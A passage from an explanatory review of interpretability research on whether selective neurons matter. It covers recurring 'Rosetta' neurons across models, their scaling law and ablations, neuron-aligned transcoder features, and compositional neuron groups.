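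The two sets differ in size and location, so the team also compared equal numbers of neurons in deeper layers. Neurons chosen by attribution gave a recovery of 18.8%, and those chosen by selectivity gave −3.1%. In the first layer, 64 neurons chosen by how much speckle changed their activations gave 29.1%, compared with 0.2% to 5.1% for random sets. Response to the noise therefore helped identify which neurons to choose, but selectivity for noise did not.

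This agrees with the 2018 finding that a neuron can respond to something without mattering for a task. But it's less surprising than the result for image classifiers, because a neuron selective for cats carries information that helps with recognising cats, while a neuron that detects noise has no obvious reason to carry information about the scene underneath.

Neurons chosen because they carry useful information can be dispensable too. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examined a classifier that uses 9,216 neurons of the language model BERT to detect text written by AI. A second classifier, trained to use as few neurons as possible, selected 53 to 92 of them. Fixing these at their average values lowered the original classifier's accuracy on GPT-4 text by 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for random neurons. The loss was similarly small for four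 other text generators and about one point for the sixth. Thousands of the remaining neurons carried overlapping information.

### Neurons that recur across models

Another way to choose neurons is to look for ones that several models learn independently. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) gave the same text or images to two models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They kept a pair if each neuron was the other's best match, and they call the neurons in these pairs Rosetta neurons.

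Larger models had more of these neurons, but they made up a smaller share of the total. Across language models with about 100 million to 30 billion weights, and image models with up to 5 billion, the number followed

R = cN^α,

where N is the total number of neurons, c is a constant and the exponent α lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share falls by 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

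Dravid and colleagues also compared pairs of models from the Pythia family that had the same size and amount of training but different random seeds:

| Weights per model | Neurons | Recurring neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

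The recurring neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others did not. For language models, the team measured how strongly each neuron's output weights favour a small set of words. For image models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron showed a single coherent feature. They treat both as rough substitutes for knowing what a neuron represents.

To explain the two trends, they assume that a network has more features than neurons and can give only the more important ones a fairly clean neuron. Let the feature ranked r have importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and let s_r be how strongly it stands out from everything else in its best neuron. The network then maximises

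Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a feature cleaner helps less once it is already clean. The solution is s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β), which is slower than N, so the share of clean neurons falls. At the same time, the features that already had clean neurons become cleaner still. Exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4. This shows that the trends could result from an efficient use of neurons, but Dravid and colleagues have not derived them from the way networks actually train.

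The theory predicts that recurring neurons represent important features. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons had matches in GPT-2. To test the prediction, the team set all of these recurring neurons to zero and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. For comparison, they deleted five random sets of non-recurring neurons, each with as many neurons from each layer as the recurring set. Deleting the recurring neurons raised perplexity sharply, and disproportionately for such a small part of the model.

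The control sets matched the recurring neurons layer by layer, so depth can't explain the difference, though it might explain some of the negative correlation in the 2018 study. The sets were not matched for how strongly the neurons usually fire, which could also affect the damage. The result fits the 2018 finding by Dalvi and colleagues that neurons with close counterparts in other networks tend to matter more.

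Of the recent studies, this one comes closest to challenging Morcos and colleagues, because the recurring neurons were both more selective and more important as a group. But Dravid and colleagues chose the neurons by recurrence and did not test whether the more selective ones were also more important. In language models, they also measured selectivity by the words a neuron promotes, while the 2018 index is based on the inputs a neuron responds to.

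Dravid and colleagues also showed that a single recurring neuron can be an excellent detector. In a larger Pythia model, they found one that responds to JavaScript and used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means finding every JavaScript function and nothing else. A non-recurring neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06. The recurring neuron is therefore useful for sorting data, but this test doesn't measure how much the model relies on it.

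### Learned features that are really neurons

If some neurons are clean and important, methods for learning features should rediscover them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that these methods often do. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few features at a time. The researchers compared each feature's weights with those of every neuron in the layer, and called the feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron.

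In the 13 transcoders examined, neuron features typically accounted for about half or more of feature activations in late layers, although they were a minority of the features. In Google's Gemma models, their share of late-layer activations rose from 57.9% in a model with 1 billion weights to 82.8% in one with 27 billion. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

Neuron features were also more reproducible. In two training runs of a transcoder with about 65,000 features, 13,000 features had a close match in the other run, and 9,600 of these were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the original layer. Their counts support this less clearly for bigger transcoders. With about a million features, 22,000 had a close match, and fewer than half of those were neuron features.

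To test how well neurons could stand in for the whole layer, the researchers kept only the most active neurons for each word, around 50 of them, and added a trained correction. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, even though the transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn may therefore make little difference to the model's predictions. Because the researchers selected neurons by how active they were at the time, and measured how well the model works with only those neurons, the experiment doesn't test whether selective neurons matter more than unselective ones.

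Neurons still had clear weaknesses. The texts that activated a neuron most strongly were about as coherent as those for a transcoder feature, but weaker activations often came from several unrelated things. Someone who looks only at a neuron's strongest responses could therefore miss much of what it does, a problem that also affected Zhou and colleagues' 2014 study of object detectors. Transcoders were also far better at representing specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the text that activated the neuron most strongly almost never did.

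An alternative is to learn features but require each one to be a combination of a limited number of neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, arranged a layer's activations in a table **A**, with one row per neuron and one column per word of text, and looked for two smaller tables such that

**A** ≈ **ZY**.

Each column of **Z** is a feature that involves only some of the neurons, because most of its entries are set to zero. The entries of **Y** measure how strongly each feature is present at each word. They can't be negative, so features can only add to one another.

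Shafran and colleagues tested the features by amplifying them while a model wrote text. Another language model then judged whether the text expressed the intended concept and was still fluent. Their features did better than sparse autoencoders and better than directions calculated from labelled examples. The features for different days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each also had its own neurons that promoted or suppressed particular days. A neuron in the shared core helps to represent all seven days, so it would look unselective if scored by day.
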